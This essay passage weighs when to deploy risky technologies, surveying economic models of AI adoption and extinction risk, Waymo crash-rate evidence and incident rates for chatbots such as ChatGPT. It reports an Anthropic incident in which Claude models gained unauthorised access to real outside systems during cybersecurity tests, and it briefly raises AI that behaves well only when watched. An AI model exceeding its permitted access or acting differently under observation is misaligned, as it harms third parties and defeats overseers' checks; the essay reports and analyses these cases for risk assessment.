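*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to AI. In the model, a new technology raises growth in every sector that adopts it, but it may turn out to have many harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some sectors then can't switch back to the old technology, and the damage is greater the more capable the new technology has become. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever happen, so it is best for more sectors to adopt the technology over time, starting with those where the potential damage is smallest.

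In the main example, the new technology initially has a 20% chance of causing a disaster, which would take 20 years on average to appear. Half of the sectors using the technology couldn't switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. The old technology grows by 2% a year, and if the new one grows by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years.

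If the new technology grows by 3.8%, adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster growth slows adoption here because it also means larger damage if things go wrong, and because a few years' delay matters less when the benefits keep growing. This holds only when the damages are large compared with the benefits. When they are small, faster growth speeds adoption up. I would not take the 60 years too literally, because the model only works when growth stays below the rate at which people discount the future, here 4%. Optimal adoption falls to zero as growth approaches that rate, and 3.8% is already close to it.

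Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, and presents a two-period model in which people can discover that an AI is harmful only through its use. The chance of discovering the harm before the second period is 50% if half of the possible users adopt the AI in the first, and 100% if all of them do.

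The table shows this calculation for an AI system that, if harmful, would do damage equal to four times its benefit. The second period counts 90% as much as the first.

| Chance that the AI is harmful | First-period adoption with no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | everyone | everyone | 69% |
| 27% | nobody | everyone | 45% |
| 35% | nobody | everyone | nobody |

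When people can undo adoption, learning by use favours releasing even a system that one expects to do more harm than good, as long as that expectation isn't too strong. This is the formal version of the case for iterative deployment. When they can't undo it, an optimist should slow down, while a moderate pessimist should still allow some use in order to learn. (One formula in Gans's 2024 draft has a minus sign where the model implies a plus. The table uses the plus.)

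Gans assumes that wide use reveals the harm before the next decision. In a column for Business and Finance, Gans mentions leaded petrol and the refrigerant Freon, which were used for decades before their harms led to bans. Gans was also concerned mainly with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, not with a disaster that would leave no second period.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a firm that learns both as it scales up a technology and as time passes, since some side effects take years to show. The firm can't scale back, and it may not bear all the harm it causes. The regulator knows no more than the firm, and perhaps less. It can set an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence comes in. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result, whatever the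 firm knows or stands to gain. Among policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never later have reason to abandon.

This resembles how developers widen access to a new model in steps, except that a regulator sets the pace. The theorem doesn't determine what the speed limit should be, so the regulator still needs estimates of the danger and the benefit to set it.

### Growth against extinction

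In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how large a risk of human extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. In the simplest version of the model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction each year it is used. Jones calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to see what the answer depends on.

How long society should run the AI depends heavily on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. At an annual extinction risk of 1%, society should run it for 40 years if each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last. Consumption grows 55-fold over that time, and the chance of extinction is about one in three. If extra consumption loses value somewhat faster, as economists often assume, there is a limit to how good consumption alone can make life. Society should then stop after four and a half years, at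 a total risk of 4%. At an annual risk of 2%, it shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

In a second version, people face a one-time risk of extinction when they adopt AI. With the ceiling in place, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% for growth of 10% a year and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100, the acceptable risk at 10% growth rises to 29%. Longer life has no such ceiling in the model, and Jones describes it as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

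These figures are limits for using AI at all, so they don't determine when to start. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until research has lowered the risk as far as it can. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, adds the option of pausing. A correction in August 2025 showed that the original code had missed the best solutions, some of which involve pausing.

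### The strongest case that delay costs lives

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the point about longer life much further in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it kept everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, the average person alive could expect to live about 1,400 more years, compared with about 40 without it. A person who cares only about the length of their own life should therefore prefer launching it to never having it if the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%.

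That figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would put the limit at 33%. It also compares launching now with never launching, and few people who want a delay want it to last forever. (Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.)

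Bostrom's timing model is more useful for this reason. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer by a constant percentage, but some people die before they can benefit. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before launch, *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. People should launch as soon as the risk of catastrophe falls to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

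The best waiting times by this formula, with Bostrom's death rates, are as follows.

| Risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 7 months |
| 20% | none | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |

A short wait is enough when safety research progresses quickly. If it barely progresses, people die during the wait and safety improves little. Long waits make sense mainly when the initial risk is very high.

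But the model's death rate is too high. To get an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom uses a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually among 8 billion people. The actual number, by Bostrom's own count, is 62 million, because most people alive are young and will die decades from now. Correcting the rate changes the waiting times but not the 97% limit. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is about 11 years at the actual death rate instead of 8 months, or slightly less than 11 years after accounting for aging. Bostrom's later models start from the same 2.5%, so their waiting times are probably also too short.

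Those later models distinguish the years before anyone can build such a system from the period after it exists but before its release. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers can study the real system, and then to slow down. The best plan is often to build the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This plan relies on one of the conditions in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, that stronger models make safety research more productive, and on developers actually stopping once they have built the system.

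In one version of his model, Bostrom adds safety tests, so that a system launches early if it keeps passing and has to wait if it keeps failing. In this kind of decision, the tests are valuable only if a bad result can delay the launch.

All of this concerns only the interests of people alive now. In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says that a full answer would have to include other important factors, and that an analysis focused on extinction risk might never get written. If future generations count, 60 million deaths a year weigh much less against the loss of everyone who might ever live. The main drawback of delay is then the risk that something else destroys humanity first.

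Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. But Bostrom says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and under the formula, anyone who starts from a high risk and expects steady progress on safety should wait years. I think the paper's most durable point is that the world without superintelligence isn't safe either. The 97% figure makes the amount of delay this rules out seem far more certain than it is.

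### If the first serious failure is final or hidden

People can learn by trial and error only if they survive their errors and notice them. Yudkowsky and John Wentworth, who both write about how to make AI systems do what people intend, argue that powerful AI may not meet these conditions. Yudkowsky worries that the first serious failure of a sufficiently capable system could kill everyone. Wentworth has stressed hidden failures, which developers can't correct because they don't see them.

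Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. The break-even rule implies that someone who agrees, and who thinks waiting could remove the danger, should accept a delay of up to about 130 years, even if each year of delay means 60 million deaths. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore disagree with Bostrom mostly about the facts, namely how likely disaster is and whether more time would help.

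People usually reply that progress is gradual, so weaker systems will fail in smaller ways first, leaving time to react. OpenAI had such a warning in 2026 during limited internal use of a new model, and paused access to it in response.

How much protection this gives depends on how quickly people respond. Suppose a fault causes 99 minor incidents for every catastrophe. If developers fix it after the first incident, there is still a 1% chance that this incident is the catastrophe, which is a large risk when the loss is 8 billion lives. If they act only after ten incidents, the chance that one of the ten is a catastrophe is almost 10%.

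The reply also assumes that the same fault causes both the small failures and the large one. Gradual progress doesn't guarantee this because, as Trager warned, successive models can still differ greatly. A system that behaves well because it is weak, or because it can tell that people are watching, produces no minor incidents to learn from.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that making an AI system safe enough to sell may take much less work, and a different kind of work, than making sure it won't cause a global catastrophe. Watching for bad behaviour in everyday use might not be enough. Researchers may have to examine the inside of the model, or deliberately train models to behave dangerously so that they can study that behaviour. A good record in everyday use is much stronger evidence about ordinary faults than about dangers that everyday use doesn't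 bring out.

### Rivals who may release anyway

In the models so far, one decision-maker chooses for everybody. A real developer has competitors, and if it waits, one of them may release a similar system. Karnofsky calls this dilemma the deployment problem and compares it to a race through a minefield in which a single mine could kill all the runners. Careful developers have to move slowly enough not to cause a disaster and fast enough that a careless one doesn't get far ahead.

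If a developer waits and a rival releases a system that is just as useful and just as dangerous, the public gets the same benefits and faces the same risk, so waiting does no harm. The delay is harmful if the rival is more careless.

Suppose that waiting five years would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, that the system would save 100,000 lives a year, and that there is an even chance of a rival releasing first. Waiting is still better unless the rival's system is at least about one percentage point more likely to cause a catastrophe than the developer's own system would be today. This calculation favors going first, because it assumes that doing so stops the rival from releasing a dangerous system later. Often it would only make the rival hurry. Karnofsky also warns that developers will easily believe their own systems are safer.

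Competition can make companies race even when all of them fear the outcome. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models rivals who choose when to deploy. Each company compares being first with being second. If a catastrophe would hurt them all equally, whoever caused it, the harm is the same either way, so only the prize for being first affects their timing. The harm would also affect their timing if the company that caused the catastrophe suffered more than the others.

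Binder (2021) adds in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that selfish developers who value their own survival should be willing to take larger risks than would be best for humanity. They might use better safety techniques to move faster, so giving them these techniques may not always reduce the danger.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates how much cooperation between a leading developer and a follower might achieve. It gives separate estimates for different assumptions about how long the final leap in capability would take at full speed.

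| Probability of global catastrophe | 18-month leap | 36-month leap |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 87% |
| Leader pauses alone | 29% | 49% |
| Both pause for 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

These probabilities follow from assumed inputs and aren't forecasts, but one can put them into the break-even rule. With an 18-month leap, a joint two-year pause lowers the risk by about 73 percentage points. Even if waiting led to 60 million deaths a year, a reduction of 1.5 points would justify the pause, assuming the catastrophe would kill everyone. The pause would therefore still be worthwhile if the model's estimate of its benefit were almost fifty times too high.

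Keeping both sides to the agreement is harder. In the 18-month case, the catch-up time shrinks from 12 months at the start of the pause to less than six after two years of compliance, so each side has less time to notice cheating and respond. A leader who pauses alone has at most 12 months before the follower overtakes. Bostrom thinks real leads are only a few months and that nobody can be sure who is ahead.

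Bostrom finds a pause by the leading developer relatively attractive because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Governments could make a pause last longer, but a national ban might exempt the military or drive the work abroad, and a global one might need intrusive enforcement or become permanent. If a pause stopped the training of new models while chips and algorithms kept improving, capabilities could also jump suddenly when it ended. Karnofsky hopes for more modest steps, such as common standards, monitoring of who is building what, and agreements between companies to share safety information or even merge. Markets don't produce such steps by themselves, and companies that work together too closely may break competition law.

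## Crash records of deployed vehicles

In RAND's model, the user enters how safe an automated vehicle is. Waymo has carried passengers in driverless cars since 2020, so people can now measure this for at least one company. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles. On the city streets where they operate, they crash much less often than human drivers do, but nobody can tell yet whether they kill fewer people.

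### Building a human baseline

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of miles driven. The hard part of comparing automated vehicles with human drivers is counting the same kinds of crashes and miles for both.

Crash rates for automated vehicles and human drivers have to cover the same roads to be comparable, as Koopman and Widen's Pennsylvania figures showed. Waymo, which publishes its own safety data, also advises against comparing its cars with the national average. Researchers therefore use human crashes and miles from the same cities, and leave out freeways if the automated vehicles don't use them.

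A fair comparison also has to use crashes of equal severity. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Until June 2025 these included even a car scraping its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it causes injury or damage above some threshold, often $1,000, and many don't report even those. NHTSA estimates that 60% of crashes with only property damage and 32% of crashes with injuries go unreported. The true number of injury crashes would then be 1 / 0.68, or about 1.47, times the number in police records. Leaving out human drivers' unreported crashes makes automated vehicles look worse than they are.

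It is also easy to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022 the US had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. Comparing it with 1.9 would make robotaxis look nearly 1.8 times as dangerous, relative to human drivers, as they are.

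### The Insurance Institute's count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US car insurers, published its own comparison in July 2026. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) started with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes from July 2021 to December 2024. Many reports described the same crash, so they covered 977 incidents in total. IIHS excluded about a quarter of these, mostly because the automation was off, the car wasn't on a public road, or the incident wasn't a crash in the usual sense, which left 736.

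They then read the written account of each crash and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They always counted crashes that set off an airbag, and generally excluded those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. They counted 159 of the 736 crashes, including the ones they marked "maybe". A Waymo with no human driver was involved in 64 of them.

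Waymo's cars drove almost 50 million driverless miles in that period, so their rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 900,509 police-reported crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Both rates exclude freeways.

| City | Waymo crashes | Driverless miles (millions) | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
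|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 4% higher |

The Austin figure means very little because it is based on so few crashes. Waymo had two, and human drivers would have had 1.9 over the same distance. With one crash fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% lower than the human rate instead of 4% higher.

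The San Francisco result probably understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo's cars drove mainly in the city itself, while the figure for human drivers covers a wider region that includes Oakland. Dense areas generally have more crashes per mile.

The overall figure also compares different mixes of cities, since San Francisco accounts for about a third of Waymo's miles but only an eighth of the human miles. This hardly matters, because the reduction is 67% when the human rates are weighted by Waymo's miles in each city.

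Teoh and colleagues had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report, and they call this perhaps the study's chief limitation. But Waymo's rate would reach the human rate only if over 40% of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes they rejected should have counted. As a check, they searched the companies' reports for signs of police involvement and found them in 16% of the rejected crashes. If that share also holds for driverless Waymos, and all of those crashes should have counted, Waymo's rate would still be about 44% lower than the human rate.

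The study is much less informative about particular kinds of crash. Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle only twice, a rate 91% lower than that of human drivers. They had three crashes with cyclists, a rate 19% higher than that of human drivers, but with so few crashes the true rate could be less than half the human rate or more than three times as high.

### Why Waymo's own figures look better

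Waymo reports that over 271.3 million miles its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. This longer record resolves some questions that the IIHS study couldn't. For example, Waymo had 9 crashes that injured a cyclist, where human drivers would have had 65.

The two sources measure different things.

| | Teoh and colleagues | Waymo |
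|---|---|---|
| Period | July 2021 to December 2024 | All driverless miles to June 2026 |
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271.3 million |
| Main outcome | Any crash a reasonable person would report | Crashes with injuries or airbag deployment |
| Correction for unreported human crashes | Removes minor crashes from Waymo's side | Adds unreported injury crashes to the human side |
| Human baseline | All drivers in the urban area | All drivers in the county, weighted towards the places where Waymo drives most |
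| Result | 68% fewer crashes | 82% fewer with any injury, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |

For injury crashes alone, the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This is a little surprising because the underlying rates are far apart. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while the IIHS study reports 0.28 and about 1.5. The two methods make very different corrections, so their agreement is some reassurance that neither correction produced the result. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, Waymo's reduction would be about 74%.

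The 95% figure is based on few events. It implies that Waymo's cars had about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, which is still large. No comparable correction exists for serious injuries that people fail to report. Waymo also marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the police report in time.

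Empty cars partly explain the low injury figures. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside to be hurt. Koopman raises this objection in *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026). Waymo's best reply is that crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were also 82% less common, and airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat.

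All these rates include crashes regardless of who caused them. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Responsibility seemed mixed or unclear in only four, although the accounts come from Waymo. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious and stopped where they shouldn't have. That may be one reason Waymo's advantage in injury crashes is smaller for front-to-rear crashes (48% fewer) than for crashes at intersections (96% fewer).

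In January 2026, almost all of this analysis still came from Waymo. Even The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* quoted someone who said the evidence would be more credible from another source, but that "no one else has picked up the baton". The IIHS study has since provided analysis from another source. It isn't entirely independent, because it uses mileage figures from Waymo, and two of its authors had written a checklist for such studies with Waymo researchers. But the human crash data come from the states, and anyone can read the crash reports, except for the parts that companies black out.

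### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are rare, and statisticians use a simple rule for rare events that haven't happened yet.

Suppose that each mile carries a probability *p* of a fatal crash, and that a fleet drives *n* miles without one. The chance of this is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. If that chance is below 5%, we can reject that value of *p* with 95% confidence. It equals 5% when *np* is the natural logarithm of 20, or about 2.996. So if an event doesn't occur in *n* trials, its rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

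Kalra and Paddock did this calculation for automated vehicles in 2016. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* explains that they took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Driverless Future points out that one crash can kill several people, so the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths. This raises the figure to 291 million miles.

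The test is also very hard to pass. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, and even a fleet twice as safe would fail more than 75% of the time.

Waymo has now driven almost that far, but its record isn't clean. Its driverless cars have been in at least three fatal crashes:

- In San Francisco in January 2025, an empty Waymo was waiting at a red light when an SUV hit the line of cars at high speed, killing one person and injuring five, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. The crash report at NHTSA (2025) lists the Waymo's speed as 0 mph. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, since the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had a safety driver.
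- In Tempe, Arizona, in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot, according to Waymo's report to NHTSA. The motorcyclist fell into the path of another car and later died in hospital.
- In Dallas in August 2026, a car hit a man and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, as police told CBS News for *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026).

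No Waymo started any of the three fatal crashes. The Dallas crash happened after the 271.3 million miles, so there were two known deaths over that distance. There could be a third, but probably not more, because Waymo's count of about three crashes with serious injury or worse includes the fatal ones.

At Kalra and Paddock's rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. The difference between two deaths and three is almost no evidence of which is safer. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the rule of three becomes 6.3, so Waymo's true rate could be as high as 2.3 deaths per 100 million miles, about twice the human rate. It could also be far below the human rate. The human rate is only a rough guide because it covers the whole country, including freeways and rural roads.

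Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo had a higher death rate than American drivers. Waymo had then driven 127 million miles with two deaths, or about one death per 64 million miles, compared with one per 80 million for human drivers. By June 2026, Waymo had driven more miles with no further deaths, and its rate was one per 136 million. A comparison that can reverse in nine months because nobody happened to die isn't strong evidence for either side. Raifman agreed that Waymo hadn't driven enough for clear conclusions, and Waymo also says it has too few miles to judge deaths separately. Koopman estimates it would take about 2 billion miles.

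### One company, mostly on city streets

Waymo is the only major US robotaxi operator that publishes its driverless mileage. Federal rules require companies to report crashes but not miles, and a crash rate can't be calculated without both, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* stresses. Teoh and colleagues found 41 reportable crashes of driverless cars from Cruise, which later closed after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, but nobody outside the company can say whether 41 was high for the distance driven. Tesla blacks out the written accounts in its crash reports. The Chinese service Apollo Go has driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but Understanding AI notes that China doesn't release public data about its crashes. Waymo's record doesn't show how safe these other companies' cars are.

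Waymo's crash record also provides little evidence about safety on faster roads. Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, objected in Zipper's article that Waymo's cars had driven mostly on streets with limits of 35 miles an hour or less. In the IIHS study, 48% of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with limits of 25 or below, compared with 8% of human crashes. Excluding freeways doesn't fully correct for this difference, since about a fifth of the human crashes still happened on roads with limits above 45, where Waymo had no crashes.

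Freeways may well be harder for these cars. In October 2025 a Waymo that wasn't supposed to use freeways took a wrong turn onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in a lane. Another driver trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. On 17 November 2026, California ordered Waymo off all its freeways because of an "imminent hazard", after encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026). A good record on city streets therefore doesn't justify releasing the cars onto other roads.

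Software updates raise a similar problem over time. Koopman thinks companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update, because miles driven by an old version may be weak evidence about the new one. But if companies did this, perhaps no version would ever drive enough miles to show that it was safe. The record so far is fairly steady, with earlier studies finding 64% and 55% fewer crashes, though a good average over past versions can't rule out a serious fault in the next one.

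Waymo's cars can also request help from remote staff, so the crash rate reflects the performance of the cars and staff together. Cummings argues that nobody should call such a car safe without describing this "human babysitting". Waymo replies that an outside auditor has found that its remote assistance follows industry best practice.

Crash counts leave out some harms. Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* mentions cars that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. If a stopped robotaxi delays an ambulance, Waymo's injury rate doesn't change.

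### Whether the average driver is the right bar

The human baseline includes people who were drunk, looking at their phones or speeding. Teoh and colleagues consider it legitimate to compare automated vehicles either with how people do drive or with how well a person could drive. Waymo uses the first comparison because it wants to measure what its cars change on today's roads. It also points out that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to calculate.

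This dispute matters less for Waymo's cars than it would for cars only slightly safer than average, because Waymo's advantage is large. Suppose bad drivers account for half of all crashes but almost none of the miles. Everyone else then crashes at half the average rate. Waymo's cars crash at 32% of the average rate, so they would be safer than these other drivers unless bad drivers accounted for more than 68% of crashes. A car 10% safer than average, as in RAND's most permissive policy, would lose its advantage if bad drivers accounted for more than 10% of crashes, so it could easily be worse than a typical sober driver.

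Koopman and Widen point out that good brakes can hide bad driving, so it also helps to compare Waymo's cars with newer human-driven cars. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25 million miles, found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

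In the net-benefit argument, *h* should strictly be the crash rate of whoever would otherwise have driven, which for a robotaxi is often a professional driver. The group Impact NYC claimed in 2026 that Waymo's cars have more crashes with serious injury or death than New York's for-hire drivers, though fewer with injuries overall. Andrew Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, says the claim is wrong. Waymo says that no public data allow such comparisons across a wide range of outcomes, so a reliable comparison may require better records of taxi and ride-hailing crashes.

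Some robotaxi trips replace no driving, for instance when the passenger would have walked or taken a bus, and those miles can only add crashes. But if Waymo's injury rate is 82% lower than that of the drivers it replaces, its fleet would increase injuries only if more than 82% of its miles were additional. That seems unlikely, even counting the many miles its cars drive empty. One can't yet do the same calculation for deaths.

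Streetsblog objects instead that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard, since drivers die at ten times the rate of transit riders. But a city can have robotaxis as well as better transit and the roundabouts that Bailey and Erickson favour.

### Evidence that arrived after release

It took more than a decade to make these comparisons possible. California began requiring crash reports in 2014, and the national rule followed in 2021. Researchers worked out how to count comparable crashes, and in 2025 some of them published a shared checklist for doing it. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the federal system still isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion. As fleets grow, the researchers won't be able to read every crash report by hand for much longer, and they want companies to report their mileage by month and place.

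Waymo had far less crash data when it started carrying passengers. In 2021 and 2022 its cars drove about 850,000 driverless miles and had one crash that met the IIHS standard. Human drivers would have had three or four, but the difference could easily be luck, so the company had to justify the release with tests and a safety case instead. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on an engineering mailing list, notes that developers always have some prior confidence in their vehicles, so the useful question is how much the miles add to it.

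As Kalra and Paddock expected, test driving didn't settle whether *s* was below *h*, so that was still a prediction when the first passengers got in. The strongest evidence came from the commercial service itself, and the record now supports the claim that *s* is below *h* for Waymo's cars on city streets, at least for injuries.

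## Usage and incident records of deployed AI models

Researchers could compare Waymo's cars with human drivers because a crash is easy to recognise, miles are easy to count, and thousands of people drive the same streets. Police grade injuries on a common scale, and a written account usually makes clear who hit whom. Calculating a similar incident rate for ChatGPT or Claude is difficult on every one of these points.

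### Counting harm and use

A crash happens at a definite moment and usually leaves visible damage, but any harm from a chatbot's bad answer comes later and somewhere else. Someone who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice may fall ill weeks afterwards, and neither the developer nor the doctor may ever connect the illness to the advice. Developers can count bad answers instead, but a bad answer is more like a car drifting out of its lane than like a crash, because most bad answers probably do no damage.

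Use is easier to count. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, reports that by July 2025 roughly 700 million people were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week. But it isn't obvious which unit to use. Miles on city streets are roughly alike, but messages range from a request for a lasagne recipe to a message from someone in despair.

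The choice of denominator can greatly change an incident rate, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) illustrates. In four incidents during cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one per 47,000. It later searched 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, or one per 120 million. Both rates are correct, but the second is over 2,500 times lower, largely because most of the transcripts in the larger search showed no sign that the model could reach the internet.

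Severity is even harder to measure. US police grade crash injuries on a five-level scale that runs from no apparent injury to death. A scale for general-purpose AI would have to rank a wrong diagnosis, a stolen password and a month of delusions against one another. It would also have no natural top, because the harm isn't bounded. Suppose a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of helping someone cause a disaster that killed a million people. That averages 1,000 deaths a year, but in 999 years out of 1,000 the incident record would include none of them.

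The human baseline depends on what people would have done without the model. They might have asked a friend, searched the web, called a helpline or told nobody, and dangerous advice from friends doesn't appear in incident reports. Causation is hard to establish because it also depends on what would have happened without the model. When someone comes to harm after months of talking to a chatbot, the transcript alone is often not enough to determine how much, if at all, the chatbot contributed.

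### The 1.2 million people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. These groups overlap, so adding the percentages would count some people more than once.

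OpenAI gave only percentages, so the Australian Psychological Society and The Decoder estimated the number of people from ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. By that estimate, about 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning. Critics can cite this figure to argue that ChatGPT is involved in a million crises a week, while supporters can argue that it is available to a million people who might otherwise have had no one to talk to.

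The figure is uncertain. OpenAI explains that a system for detecting rare conversations has to accept some false alarms, or it will miss too many real cases. A measured share of 0.15% could come from a true share of 0.1%, if the detector caught 80% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.07% of all other users, or from a true share of 0.3%, if it missed half of the real cases and raised no false alarms. OpenAI calls the numbers its current best estimates and warns that later ones may not be directly comparable.

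Even an exact figure would be hard to compare with the general population. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. If each of them had been planning for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would have been planning in any given week. If each had been planning all year, the weekly share would have been 1.4%. The 0.15% figure for ChatGPT lies between the two, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT users are at higher or lower risk than other people.

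The larger problem with OpenAI's 0.15% figure is that it counts people who arrive in distress but doesn't measure what happens to them afterwards. The World Health Organization estimates that 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 73,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. If it raised or lowered their risk by 10%, about 7,000 more or fewer would die each year, and OpenAI could report 0.15% in either case.

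National death statistics probably wouldn't reveal the difference either. About 49,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If a fifth of Americans used ChatGPT and it raised their risk by 10%, there would be about 1,000 more deaths a year. But the US total rose by about 2,200 between 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A regulator could notice extra road deaths in an automated fleet because crash reports identify the vehicle, whereas death certificates don't list the chatbots a person used.

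### Comparing ChatGPT with older versions of itself

OpenAI compared its updated GPT-5 with its own earlier models. Clinicians rated answers in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the updated model behaved as OpenAI wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. OpenAI chose these conversations because models tend to fail on them, so the remaining 9% isn't the failure rate in ordinary use.

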